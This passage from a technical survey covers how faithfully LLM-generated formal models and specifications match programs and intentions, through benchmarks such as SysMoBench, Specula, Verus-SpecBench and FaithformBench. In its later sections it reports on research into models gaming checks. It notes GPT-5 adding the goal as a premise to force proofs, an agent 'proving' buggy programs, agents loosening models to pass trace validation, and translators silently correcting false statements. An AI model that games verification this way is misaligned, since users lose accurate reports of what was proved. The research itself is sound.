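Without credits, the price is $37.50 × 0.6 + $10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, which is over budget. With credits, the price before tax is $37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.125. The visitor can pay $15 of this with credits that cost $9 and the remaining $23.125 in cash. The total is then $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, which is within budget. The solver returns both scenarios, one that supports the chatbot's "no" and one that refutes it. They differ in whether the visitor uses credits, so the chatbot can ask about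 credits or explain the option. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's "no".

The service handles ambiguous wording separately. By default, three language models translate each claim, and the service accepts a translation only if all three translations mean the same thing. Otherwise it reports an ambiguity, with two of the translations and a situation that is possible under one but not the other. AWS's *Address failed automated reasoning tests* advises developers to have their application ask the user for clarification when this happens. Its example is "Can they take leave?", where "they" could refer to any type of employee.

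An and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4% on a set of questions about policies. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%. The service they tested approved 169 (14.9%) of the 1,131 statements that followed from the policy and 10 of the 558 that did not, so about 5.6% of its approvals were wrong.

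When one language model translated each claim instead of three, the service approved 28.0% of the valid statements, and 7.8% of its approvals were wrong. Requiring agreement therefore prevented some wrong approvals but also many correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging the statements directly with extended thinking, approved 55.0% of the valid ones, and 7.3% of its approvals were wrong. Approvals from Amazon's service with three models were only slightly more reliable than Claude's. The service is most useful where a wrong approval does much more harm than a missing one. Asking users to resolve ambiguities could help it approve more of the valid statements, but in this test it had to decide without asking.

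### Whether agents ask when they should

Agents that write code have the same problem as agents that write formal models, and researchers have measured their questions more thoroughly. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 419 programming tasks with incomplete requirements and 80 with complete ones. For each incomplete task, it lists the questions an agent should ask. GPT-5.5, run at low reasoning effort and instructed to ask a question or write code, asked only 15% of the listed questions, though 59% of the questions it did ask were on the list.

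CONTRA first collects many possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change the program. For each question, a language model writes two plausible answers and three programs for each answer. CONTRA runs all six programs on the same inputs. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, two programs for one answer agree on a result and two programs for the other agree on a different result. Requiring two programs to agree reduces the chance that a bug in one of them makes a question look important.

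With CONTRA, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the listed questions, and 50% of the questions it asked were on the list. Comparing programs makes the questions more relevant but also removes some good ones. When Fang and colleagues left out the comparison for the smaller model GPT-5-mini, the agent asked 39% of the listed questions instead of 35%, but 28% of its questions were on the list, down from 36%. CONTRA may discard a good question because none of its inputs reveals the difference between the programs. A solver could reduce this problem where the agent has a formal model for each answer.

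Answers to an agent's questions can greatly improve its results. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agents had instructions to clarify important details before they started, and a language model with the full requirements played the client. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without answers, 49% after asking questions, and 75% with the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore recovered more than half of what each model lost through missing information, but left them 26 and 32 percentage points below their results with the full requirements. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that asked questions, with 67%.

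These experiments focus on incomplete requirements, as does *ClarEval* (2026), which creates its tasks by removing the goal, leaving out constraints or using vague terms. This work provides little evidence about whether an agent would ask about an outside library or the right level of abstraction.

An agent can also misunderstand an answer. Li and colleagues tested each agent on the requirements after it had finished asking questions. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement left out of the original request, the agents described it incorrectly in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases, depending on the model. An agent that writes formal models can check for some of these errors mechanically. If the shopkeeper has said that an order of exactly 100 gets free delivery, the agent can store that answer as a test and evaluate the final formula at 100.

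## Whether a generated model matches the program

An agent can translate the code wrongly even when it has all the information it needs. If it leaves out an error path, for instance, the engine can correctly prove that the model never fails, although the program does.

For a single function, a proof carries over to the program if the model and the program return the same result for every input.

### Conformance

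For a system that runs in steps, the comparison is between steps. Let α(s) be the model state that represents the program state s. Two conditions are enough:

- α maps every starting state of the program to a permitted starting state of the model.
- Whenever the program can step from s to s′, the model can step from α(s) to α(s′), or the two are the same model state.

By induction, every state the program can reach corresponds to a state the model can reach, so an invariant that holds in all reachable states of the model also holds in the program. Tolmach and Klaus observe that autoformalization of protocols and concurrent designs tends to omit this argument.

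A large program has too many possible steps to check one by one, so tools record the steps it takes while running and compare them with the model's steps. Agreement between the two is called conformance. It is evidence that the model is faithful to the program, but the program may also take steps that the tools did not record.

If the model lacks a step that the program can take, the engine may prove an invariant that the program breaks. If the model instead includes a step that the program cannot take, any invariant the engine proves still holds for the program, but the engine may return counterexamples that could never happen in the program.

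### SysMoBench

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, tested how well language models write TLA+ models of existing systems. Their benchmark has eleven systems, with between 175 and 5,360 lines of source code:

- a spinlock, a mutex, a read-write mutex and a ring buffer from the operating system Asterinas;
- the Raft implementations of Etcd and Redis (Raft is a protocol by which a group of servers elects a leader and keeps identical copies of a log);
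- the leader election of ZooKeeper and the replication protocol of Xline;
- a queue, a lock server and a key-value store that a compiler called PGo generated.

Each task lists the actions a model must include and the details it should omit. For example, a model of a spinlock (a lock that a waiting thread keeps trying to take) must include locking, unlocking, the atomic operation that takes the lock, and the waiting, but should omit debug formatting.

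The evaluation has four phases. The syntax phase checks whether a parser accepts the model. In the runtime phase, TLC runs the model, and the score is the share of the model's actions that TLC reaches without an error. The conformance phase compares the model with recorded runs of the real system. In the last phase, TLC checks invariants that experts wrote, such as that at most one thread holds the lock. "Invariants" here include liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens. A model that fails the syntax or runtime phase does not go on to the next. According to the code repository, sys-intelligence's *SysMoBench*, syntax and runtime each count for 15% of the overall score, and conformance and invariants each count for 35%.

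Generated models use their own names for variables and actions, so a language model matches them to the names in the logs and the invariants. A wrong match could distort the scores. Cheng, Tang and colleagues inspected the matches and found them correct. They also took correct models of the spinlock and Etcd, made ten variants with different names and levels of detail, and reported perfect scores for them.

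In the original experiments, an agent had five attempts at each system, and its best model counted. These are the percentages for agents that received the source code and the task description:

| System | Language model | Syntax | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinlock | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spinlock | GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Spinlock | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 80 | 86 |
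| Spinlock | DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Etcd Raft | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 25 | 8 | 69 |
| Etcd Raft | GPT-5 | 48 | – | – | – |
| Etcd Raft | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | – | – | – |
| Etcd Raft | DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | – | – | – |

All four language models wrote valid TLA+ for ZooKeeper, but none of the generated models passed the runtime phase. Across the benchmark, the generated models violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties. Many of the liveness violations came from wrong assumptions about fairness, the requirement that an action that remains possible must eventually happen.

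A second agent translated the code statement by statement before assembling a model. On Etcd, with Claude Sonnet 4, it raised the conformance score to 15% and the invariant score to 92%. On the PGo queue, with each of the four language models, it scored 100% on syntax, runtime and invariants, but 0% on conformance. A formal model can thus satisfy every property on the experts' list without matching the program's recorded behaviour. However, some of these zeros may reflect a difference in step size. PGo's logs are very detailed, and an otherwise correct model with coarser steps can fail the comparison.

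### The 2026 rerun

The team reran the benchmark with newer language models and reported the results in a May 2026 article published by SIGOPS, the operating-systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery. The leading models scored near 100% on syntax, but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Individual invariant scores ranged from 16% to 81%, with Gemini 3.1 scoring highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on the Asterinas locks but scored only 25% overall on each of Redis Raft and Xline.

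The conformance scores are not directly comparable with those of 2025, because the team had changed the method. Originally, TLC replayed whole runs. When it reached a step that the model could not reproduce, it could not continue to the steps after it. The newer method, transition validation, cuts each run into triples of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. For the spinlock, one triple might be:

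| Before | Action | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lock free, thread 1 waiting | Thread 1 takes the lock | Lock taken, thread 1 holds it |

TLC checks each triple separately to see whether the model's version of the action can lead from the first state to the second. This gives a pass rate for each action, and each failure points to a particular step in the log.

Transition validation tests whether the model permits what the program did, but not whether it forbids what the program cannot do. A model in which any action could lead to any state would pass the test on every triple, but it would fail the invariants phase, because TLC would find a state in which two threads hold the lock. A high conformance score therefore means little without a high invariant score, and the PGo queue shows that the reverse is also true.

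### Two errors in a model of ZooKeeper

ZooKeeper is a coordination service for distributed systems. Its servers elect a leader by sending each other votes. The SIGOPS article explains two errors in Claude Sonnet's model of this election.

In the code, each server stores the votes it receives in a map with one entry per sender, so a server's new vote overwrites its old one. The model used a set:

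```
recvVotes' = recvVotes \cup {newVote}
```

The prime marks the value after the step, and `\cup` is set union, so the old vote stays in the set next to the new one. A faithful version would replace the sender's entry:

```
recvVotes' = [recvVotes EXCEPT ![sender] = newVote]
```

Suppose there are five servers, so three votes make a majority. A and B vote for X, while C votes for X and then switches to Y. The code counts two votes for X, but the model's set still holds C's old vote, so a check that counts the votes in the set finds three. X could then win the election in the model but not in ZooKeeper. Transition validation can catch the error as soon as C's second vote arrives, because C's only vote in the recorded state is then for Y, and the model cannot produce that state.

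The other error concerns election rounds. Each server has a logical clock that holds its current round, and each message carries its sender's round. When a server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, the code first advances the server's clock to 2 and then processes the message. The model had one action for handling messages, with this guard, a condition that must hold before the action can happen:

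```
m.electionEpoch <= logicalClock[s]
```

The guard requires 2 <= 1 for this message, so the server in the model cannot process it. Real servers process such messages in every election round. An engine could prove that no server in the model ever handles a message from a later round than its own, but this property does not hold for ZooKeeper.

Both errors remove steps that the real system takes, so a proof about this model may not apply to ZooKeeper. The set of votes also adds states that ZooKeeper never enters, which can lead to false counterexamples.

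The team concludes that language models tend to reproduce the textbook protocol. Accumulating votes as evidence is a common pattern in formal-methods textbooks. When the team asked Claude for a model of Etcd's Raft implementation, it produced essentially the specification in the appendix of the Raft paper. That specification passed the syntax check and ran in TLC, but had little to do with how Etcd divides its work into steps.

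This explains well how a model can be valid TLA+ and still not match the code, but it is probably not the only cause of low scores. In 2025, agents also did badly on programs generated by PGo, in which many variables have meaningless names and the code doesn't resemble textbook code. With those programs, the agents more likely had trouble understanding the code at all.

In a largely favourable review of the benchmark, Murat Demirbas (2026) objects that a language model that copies the code line by line may score better on conformance than one that abstracts well, although choosing what to leave out is, in Demirbas's view, the hardest skill in TLA+. The task descriptions also settle much of that choice in advance. Demirbas adds that five of the seven distributed systems are variations on consensus or leader election. Because a good abstraction may score poorly, a low score doesn't always show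 that a formal model is wrong. Abstraction doesn't explain the ZooKeeper errors, however, since no sensible abstraction would keep votes that the system has discarded.

### Specula

The same team develops Specula, an agent that writes TLA+ models of existing code and uses them to look for bugs. According to the SIGOPS article, which cites the benchmark's leaderboard, Specula achieved full conformance and invariant scores on the SysMoBench tasks.

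In *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent such as Claude Code first derives invariants from the code, comments, tests and issue reports, and must cite evidence for each. This helps stop the agent from giving a protocol's textbook invariant when the program departs from it. For instance, standard Raft requires a committed log entry to be on the disks of a majority of servers, but MongoDB can be set to report an entry as committed when a majority holds it only in memory. Specula found this in the revision history and wrote a weaker invariant for MongoDB.

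The invariants determine how much detail the model needs. For the concurrent hash map Papaya, one invariant is that no entry gets lost, so the model includes the slots that hold the entries. It leaves out the hash function because no invariant depends on it.

While writing the model, the agent notes the place in the code that corresponds to each action. It adds logging at those places, runs the system, and has TLC check whether the model can reproduce the logs. If the check fails, the agent repairs the model or the logging and tries again. Checking a model against logs in this way is called trace validation, and transition validation is a variant of it.

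To pass this check, an agent may make the model too permissive. In Kudu's Raft implementation, for example, a follower copies log entries from a leader. To reproduce a recorded run, an agent let the model's follower replace the end of its log with whatever a message contained. The repaired model passed trace validation. But suppose the follower has committed entries 1 to 3, and a delayed message arrives that contains only entry 2. The model then cuts off entry 3, which the real program would keep because the message doesn't conflict with its log.

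Specula catches such repairs by checking the model against the protocol's invariants. Here TLC found a violation of the invariant that any two servers agree on every entry both have committed. The correct repair removes entries only when they conflict with the message. If the agent instead makes the model too strict, trace validation should reject it, provided the logs contain a step the model now forbids.

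When TLC finds a violation in a model that has passed these checks, Specula tries to make the running program follow the same sequence of events. Of the violations that reached this stage, 47.5% were real bugs. Another 48.8% were not, and the agent used what it had learned to correct the model or its invariants. Trace validation had therefore missed many errors. If TLC finds no violation, there is nothing to replay, and a step missing from the model can go unnoticed.

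Cheng, Su and colleagues also used the benchmark's four measures on five other systems, including MongoDB. They compared Specula with Claude Code on its own and with Claude Code plus the official TLA+ tools. The scores are percentages:

| Agent | Syntax | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specula, Opus 4.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 100 | 79 | 70 | 84 |
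| Claude Code with TLA+ tools, Opus 4.8 | 100 | 82 | 75 | 82 |
| Specula, Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Specula, Haiku 4.5 | 95 | 56 | 51 | 17 |

The TLA+ tools made little difference, but the weaker Sonnet 4.6 with Specula's procedure outscored Opus 4.8 without it. The procedure still needs a capable language model, as the results for Haiku 4.5 show. The comparison somewhat favours Specula, because Specula repairs the formal models it generates until they pass trace validation, and the conformance score measures much the same thing. The team that built Specula also designed the benchmark and wrote the invariants for these five systems.

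### What a full score leaves unchecked

A conformance score covers only code that ran during recording. In one test of the Asterinas read-write mutex, the action for taking an upgradeable read lock had no triples because the recorded run never called `upread()`. A model could therefore describe that action in any way without failing a triple. The per-action results show this gap, but they don't show when the recording missed a rare ordering of events within an action that did run.

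The logs also simplify the program's state. SysMoBench can represent a server's log by its length and the term of its last entry. In Raft, a term is a numbered period with at most one leader. Logs with the terms 1, 1, 3 and 1, 2, 3 both become (3, 3). A follower receiving new entries may have to check the term of an entry in the middle, which this summary omits. The team relaxes the comparison by hand in such cases and says it has no systematic policy for doing so.

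A full invariant score means only that the expert-written properties held in the states TLC explored. Cheng, Su and colleagues acknowledge that a model can remain inconsistent with the code in ways Specula did not catch, and that bugs in those places can go undetected.

### Differential fuzzing

Trace validation suits systems whose behaviour depends on the order of events. For a function that always returns the same result for the same input, Tolmach and Klaus describe differential fuzzing, which takes less work. A tester compiles the model, runs it and the original program on the same generated inputs, and compares the results. The model must be executable, so this method can't check an IML model with opaque functions.

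Differential fuzzing would reveal several of the translation errors described earlier. An exact comparison would expose the rounding in the netting program at payments such as 0.1 and 0.2. The repaired model of `total` returns 0 for −1, while the Python loop runs until it hits the tester's time limit. For `with_fee`, the tester must also compare the caller's list after the call, because the program and a model that copies the list return the same result.

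Tolmach and Klaus note that the method doesn't prove that the model and the program are equivalent. Random inputs are particularly bad at finding errors that affect few values. If a model is wrong for one of the 2³² values of a 32-bit integer, a million random tests have about a 99.98% chance of missing the error.

### Comparing region by region

Region decomposition finds narrow cases much more reliably, as it did with the number 23 in the function `outer`. Lin and colleagues propose using it to assess whether a model is functionally equivalent to its program. They write that listing every region makes mismatches between intended and modelled behaviour "explicit and actionable".

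ImandraX computes the regions from the model alone, so the list of regions contains no independent information about the program. If the agent translates the discount function and writes 200 where the Python has 100, the decomposition is still complete and consistent, but its boundary is at 200. A person who knows the discount rule might notice the wrong number, but ImandraX can't detect it because it doesn't compare the model with the Python.

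Running the generated tests on the original Python can provide the missing comparison with the model. The tests reliably catch a wrong boundary only if they include the values immediately on both sides of it. For standard customers, tests at 0 and 201 would pass, but a test at 200 would fail because the model returns 0 and the program returns 10.

Even tests on both sides of every boundary in the model can miss a case that the agent left out. Suppose the program gives standard customers 25 on orders above 5,000 and the model lacks that rule. The model's only boundary lies between 100 and 101, so the tests use these two amounts and pass without trying a larger order. A coverage tool, which records the lines of a program that run during a test, would show that the tests never reached the missing rule. Random amounts up to 10,000 would also expose it almost immediately, since about half of them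 are above 5,000. For executable models, it makes sense to run the original program on both region tests, for narrow cases that the model contains, and random tests with a coverage report, for cases that it may lack.

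## Whether a generated specification matches what was meant

A tester can check a formal model of a program against recorded runs, but a specification describes what somebody wants the program to do, and often the only record of that is a few sentences of English. If the specification allows wrong results or excludes valid inputs, a solver or prover can correctly prove that a faulty program meets it.

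### Sound and complete specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) represents a requirement as a set of pairs (x, y), where x is a valid input and y is a correct output for x. Let R be the set that the requirement's writer has in mind, and F the set that the formal specification accepts. The specification is sound if it accepts only pairs in R (F ⊆ R), complete if it accepts every pair in R (R ⊆ F), and faithful if it is both (F = R).

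Soundness and completeness also apply separately to a specification's precondition and postcondition. A sound precondition accepts no invalid input, and a complete one accepts every valid input. For valid inputs, a sound postcondition accepts no incorrect output, and a complete one accepts every correct output.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a search in a sorted list. The program should return the leftmost position of a number k, counting from 0, or −1 if k is not in the list. Each of these four specifications has one fault:

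| Fault | Test that exposes it | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition requires every element to be larger than the one before | Rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Incomplete precondition |
| Precondition checks only the list's length | Accepts the unsorted list 3, 2, 3 | Unsound precondition |
| Postcondition requires a position where k occurs | Rejects the correct output −1 for k = 24 in the first list | Incomplete postcondition |
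| Postcondition allows any position where k occurs | Accepts position 3 for k = 20 in the first list, where the answer is 1 | Unsound postcondition |

The unsound postcondition lets an engine prove that a wrong program, such as one that returns position 3, is correct, and the incomplete postcondition makes a correct program fail verification.

For preconditions, the effects are reversed. If the precondition requires every element to be larger than the one before, k occurs at most once, so an engine can prove that a program returning any position of k returns the leftmost. That program may still return the wrong position when numbers repeat. If the precondition checks only the length, the engine must also consider unsorted lists, and a correct binary search fails verification. For example, a binary search for the leftmost 2 in the list 3, 2, 3 ends at position 0, finds a 3 there and returns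 −1, although 2 is at position 1.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms differently. Under its definition, a specification accepts any output for an input that its precondition excludes, so a precondition that excludes valid inputs makes the specification unsound. "Too strict" and "too loose" are clearer terms. A specification can let a wrong program through if its precondition is too strict or its postcondition is too loose.

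### Vacuous and weak specifications

The strictest precondition is one that no input can meet. Suppose the precondition of the discount function is that the amount is both above 100 and below 100. The specification {P} C {Q} restricts only what C does on inputs that meet P. No input does, so the specification holds for every program, and logicians call it vacuously true. A postcondition can also restrict nothing, for example if it requires the discount to be either at most 20 or more than 20. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a similar failure in Lean, where an automatically generated file compiled even though it defined a congruent number as `True`.

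An engine can detect these extremes by proving that the precondition is always false or the postcondition always true. Wang and colleagues ran this check in an experiment with Verus. Four systems, using five language models including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, wrote specifications and proofs for 762 Rust functions, each of which also had a reference specification. Verus accepted 7,134 of the 13,716 results, and the team examined 7,081 of those. Only 104 had a provably vacuous precondition or postcondition.

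Postconditions that restrict the result, but not enough, are harder to detect. One function in the experiment should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated postcondition required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. It would accept [9] for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3].

The order of quantifiers can also make a statement too weak. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set reaches a maximum, meaning there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. If a translator swaps the quantifiers, the statement becomes "for every y there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is trivially true because x can be y. Lean accepts both versions as well-formed.

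### Why no engine can settle the match

A solver or prover could try to prove a specification equivalent to the author's intention only if someone had first written that intention as a formula. That formula might not match the intention either.

The English text doesn't always show what the author meant either. For example, someone who writes the comment "always returns a positive value" may or may not mean to allow 0. A program that compares this comment with the formula `g x > 0` would return the same verdict in both cases, so it would sometimes be wrong. A more powerful program would have the same problem, because nothing in its input shows which the author meant.

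Clarifying questions can supply some of the missing information about what was meant. Other methods compare the specification with a substitute for the intention, such as tests, a reference specification or a person's judgement, so their results are only as reliable as the substitute.

### Running specifications on tests

Verus specifications are logical conditions that usually cannot run. Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus feature that compiles such conditions into Rust functions returning true or false, so they could test specifications on concrete cases. Their benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, has 581 tasks from the programming contest site Codeforces. For each task, an agent reads the problem in English and writes a precondition and a postcondition.

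Codeforces's official tests provide valid inputs with correct outputs. Many of the remaining cases come from "hacks", inputs that contestants write to break each other's programs. If Codeforces rejects a hack as invalid, the precondition should reject it too. If the hack is valid, the postcondition should match the site's checker in accepting or rejecting the attacked program's output. A task has 234 test cases on average, and a specification must pass all of them.

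These are the percentages of tasks that agents solved with a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per task. The last column counts only tests that the specification should accept:

| Model | All tests | Valid inputs and correct outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8 | 76.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3 | 31.8 |
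| GLM-5.1 | 21.5 | 24.8 |

Without tests with invalid inputs and wrong outputs, the evaluation would have missed many faults, especially in GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications. The three lowest-scoring models, all open-weight, often made syntax errors, so their scores partly reflect unfamiliarity with Verus.

GPT-5.3-Codex often wrote correct programs for tasks it had specified incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 tasks where the model's specification was wrong and each input had only one correct output. The model solved 153 of them (82%) in Python. This is likely because a contest program only has to work on valid inputs, while a specification must also identify the invalid ones.

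Passing a finite set of tests doesn't prove that a specification is right. In the VerusEval experiment, 1,672 of the 7,081 accepted specifications (23.6%) failed at least one test. Another 4,749 passed every available test, but Verus could prove only 63.2% of these equivalent to the reference. Some of the rest may be equivalent too, since a failed proof attempt doesn't show that the specifications differ.

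To measure what the tests miss, Wang and colleagues seeded faults. They took specifications that were equivalent to the reference, made each a little stricter or looser, and had Verus confirm the change:

| Change | Altered specifications | Caught by tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter precondition | 394 | 391 |
| Looser precondition | 62 | 46 |
| Looser postcondition | 415 | 334 |
| Stricter postcondition | 72 | 0 |

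The tests missed every postcondition that was stricter than the task required, because their correct outputs came from running one reference program. Suppose a task lets a program return any position of k, but the reference program always returns the leftmost. A postcondition that demands the leftmost position then passes every test, although it would reject other correct programs. The Codeforces tests can catch some of these overly strict postconditions because they include accepted outputs from different contestants' programs.

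The tests missed one loosened precondition because each invalid input broke two conditions at once. The original precondition required N to be above 0 and the array to have N elements. When the team deleted the requirement that N be above 0, the altered precondition still rejected every invalid input because the array had the wrong length. Tests should therefore include invalid inputs that break only one condition each.

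Deliberately adding faults to the program can show whether the specification is too weak. In the background section, the discount function's postcondition requires a result between 0 and 20. A faulty version that gives premium customers no discount on small orders still meets this postcondition. An engine can detect that the faulty version passes, but a person has to decide whether the specification should rule it out.

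### Comparing with a reference specification

A reference specification allows a comparison over all inputs. Let P and Q be the generated precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ the reference ones. Wang and colleagues had Verus try to prove four implications:

- P₀ ⇒ P, which fails if the generated precondition is too strict;
- P ⇒ P₀, which fails if it is too loose;
- Q ⇒ Q₀, which fails if the generated postcondition is too loose;
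- Q₀ ⇒ Q, which fails if it is too strict.

Only 42.3% of the accepted specifications passed this comparison, the tests and the check for vacuity. The checks found a concrete counterexample or a proof of vacuity for about 24% of the accepted specifications. Most of the others that failed did so only because Verus did not prove an implication, so they may not be defective. Judged against the references, the true share of defective specifications is probably between 24% and 57.7%.

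Verus's acceptance rate was also a poor way to rank the systems. When the systems used GPT-4o, Verus accepted 77.0% of AutoVerus's specifications and 73.4% of StarVerus's. But about one in eight of AutoVerus's postconditions was provably always true, compared with fewer than one in 200 of StarVerus's.

The references can be wrong. Wang and colleagues selected 61 that looked suspicious and found likely defects in 36. One of these, for a function that returns the smallest element of an array, didn't require the result to be in the array. All 11 accepted specifications for this function did, so the comparison had penalized them for being better than the reference. After the team repaired the reference, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to it.

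In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether the generated specifications matched what was meant. VeriFast is a verifier for C and other languages that specializes in programs that manipulate memory. The team gave 303 C functions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each function came in three versions, one with an English description of the intended behaviour and two with a formal precondition and postcondition. The models had to add whatever VeriFast needed for a proof.

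In this study, the proofs were a bigger obstacle than the specifications. Of the 2,727 results, 92% had a precondition and postcondition equivalent to or stronger than the intended ones, but only 31.4% passed verification. In a sample of failures, 94% of the errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge of the verifier, such as its syntax and memory rules.

The result is less reassuring for agents that start from English, because 114 of the 116 specifications that were weaker than intended came from the English versions, making up 12.5% of the results for those versions. Counting stronger specifications as successes is also generous, because a stronger precondition may exclude valid inputs.

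### Errors that help the proof

Most of these tests start from a correct requirement, but people also write false ones. If a translator corrects a false comment about a program without telling the user, the resulting verification goal is true, and the user may take its proof as confirmation of the original comment.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, measured this with 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions. GPT-5.2 altered each step to make it false, and eight language models translated both versions into Lean. A theorem prover then tried to prove and to refute each translation. The team distinguishes two errors:

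- Error induction turns a valid step into a false formal statement.
- Silent correction turns an invalid step into a true one.

In one example, a step has the premise 3ˣ = 5, and its correct conclusion contains the number 45, as it would for 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5. An altered version of the step has 51 instead. When a model called Kimina formalized the correct step, it declared x a real number, so the premise holds for x near 1.46. For the altered step, it declared x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is never true and the false conclusion follows vacuously.

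Models trained specifically to translate mathematics into Lean made silent corrections most often. Of these, Goedel had the highest rate on the three harder problem sets, although it was also the best at translating correct steps. The general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made silent corrections considerably less often. Cornish and colleagues suspect that the corrections are a side effect of training models to produce provable statements. Their counts of silent corrections are lower bounds, because the prover may fail to prove a translation that is true.

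General-purpose chatbots still correct flawed arguments when asked to formalize them. In an example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a user gave a chatbot a flawed proof of a true statement and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a different, correct proof, which established the statement but did not show whether the user's argument was valid.

Feedback from the checker can also lead an agent away from the original meaning. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested translations of 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled in Lean and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. A GPT-5.2 agent with access to search, a draft translator and Lean's error messages produced translations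 that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% of the statements had translations that counted as faithful. Human reviewers agreed with the rejection of 54 of the 67 translations that compiled but did not count as faithful.

Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 counted as faithful. With only Lean's error messages, it produced 203, of which 127 counted as faithful. The feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but it also raised the number that compiled without counting as faithful from 9 to 76. When the agent had access to error messages, 82.9% of runs with one or two steps ended in a faithful translation, compared with 11.5% of runs with 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements probably also needed more steps, so the repairs may not be the only cause of this drop.

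In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models change the meaning of a problem so that a proof succeeds. They gave 303 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion in English, to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. When a model wrote the formal premises, goal and proof together, Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. Even when the prompt named the answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, the models usually reported failure rather than forcing a proof.

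The results changed when the model first wrote the premises and goal, then received them back with instructions to add only a proof. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added new premises, most often the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, but some of its original translations were wrong in ways that made the proof easy.

In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to be tested is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The missing rule is that whoever won the most medals in the place where an event was held also won the most at that event. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, then added the conclusion as another premise, though it still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion.

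A program can catch GPT-5's additions by comparing the premises before and after the proof, or prevent them by not letting the model edit the premises. Neither measure helps with DeepSeek-R1's error, because it was present from the start. Lahiri's agent, described earlier, "proved" almost every buggy program when its only task was to satisfy the verifier. Kim and colleagues' models could report failure, which may partly explain why they gamed the task less.

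### Language models as judges

Using a language model to compare a specification with the English requirement costs much less than using an expert, but the model sometimes approves incorrect specifications. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications for Verus-SpecBench, it approved 49 of the 191 (26%) that compiled but failed a test. Even if it had also approved all of its roughly 336 correct specifications, about 13% of its approvals would have been wrong.

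A judge that reads the code instead of the requirement can be even less informative. In the VerusEval experiment, such a judge gave the accepted specifications an average score of 0.93 out of 1, while Verus could prove only 46.8% of them equivalent to the reference. When the judge was given the reference instead of the code, the average fell to 0.78.

The pair of judges that Zhang and colleagues used was more reliable. An expert reviewed 70 translations that both judges had accepted and agreed with 67 of the decisions. Their rejections were less reliable, and this becomes a serious problem when translators improve. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. Then the share of its rejections that are real errors is

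e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose the judge approves 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the rejections are real errors, but if only 1% are wrong, just 8% of the rejections are. Meanwhile, the share of approved translations that are wrong falls from about 4.5% to 0.1%.

Zhang and colleagues saw this effect when GPT-5.2 judged two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted each model's translations of 83% of the statements, compared with 21% for its own translations without tools. A review of the 54 rejected translations classified only 4 as translation errors. Lean proved the two translations equivalent in nine pairs that GPT-5.2 had graded differently.

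The newer models thus appear to translate mathematics far more faithfully than those in most of the experiments above. This evidence has limits, since Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two models that reviewed the rejections, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and the textbooks were public, so they may have been in the training data.

### Agreement between independent translations

If two translators work independently and produce equivalent formulas, a shared mistake is less likely. However, different language models make correlated errors. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and the team warns against treating this as independent confirmation.

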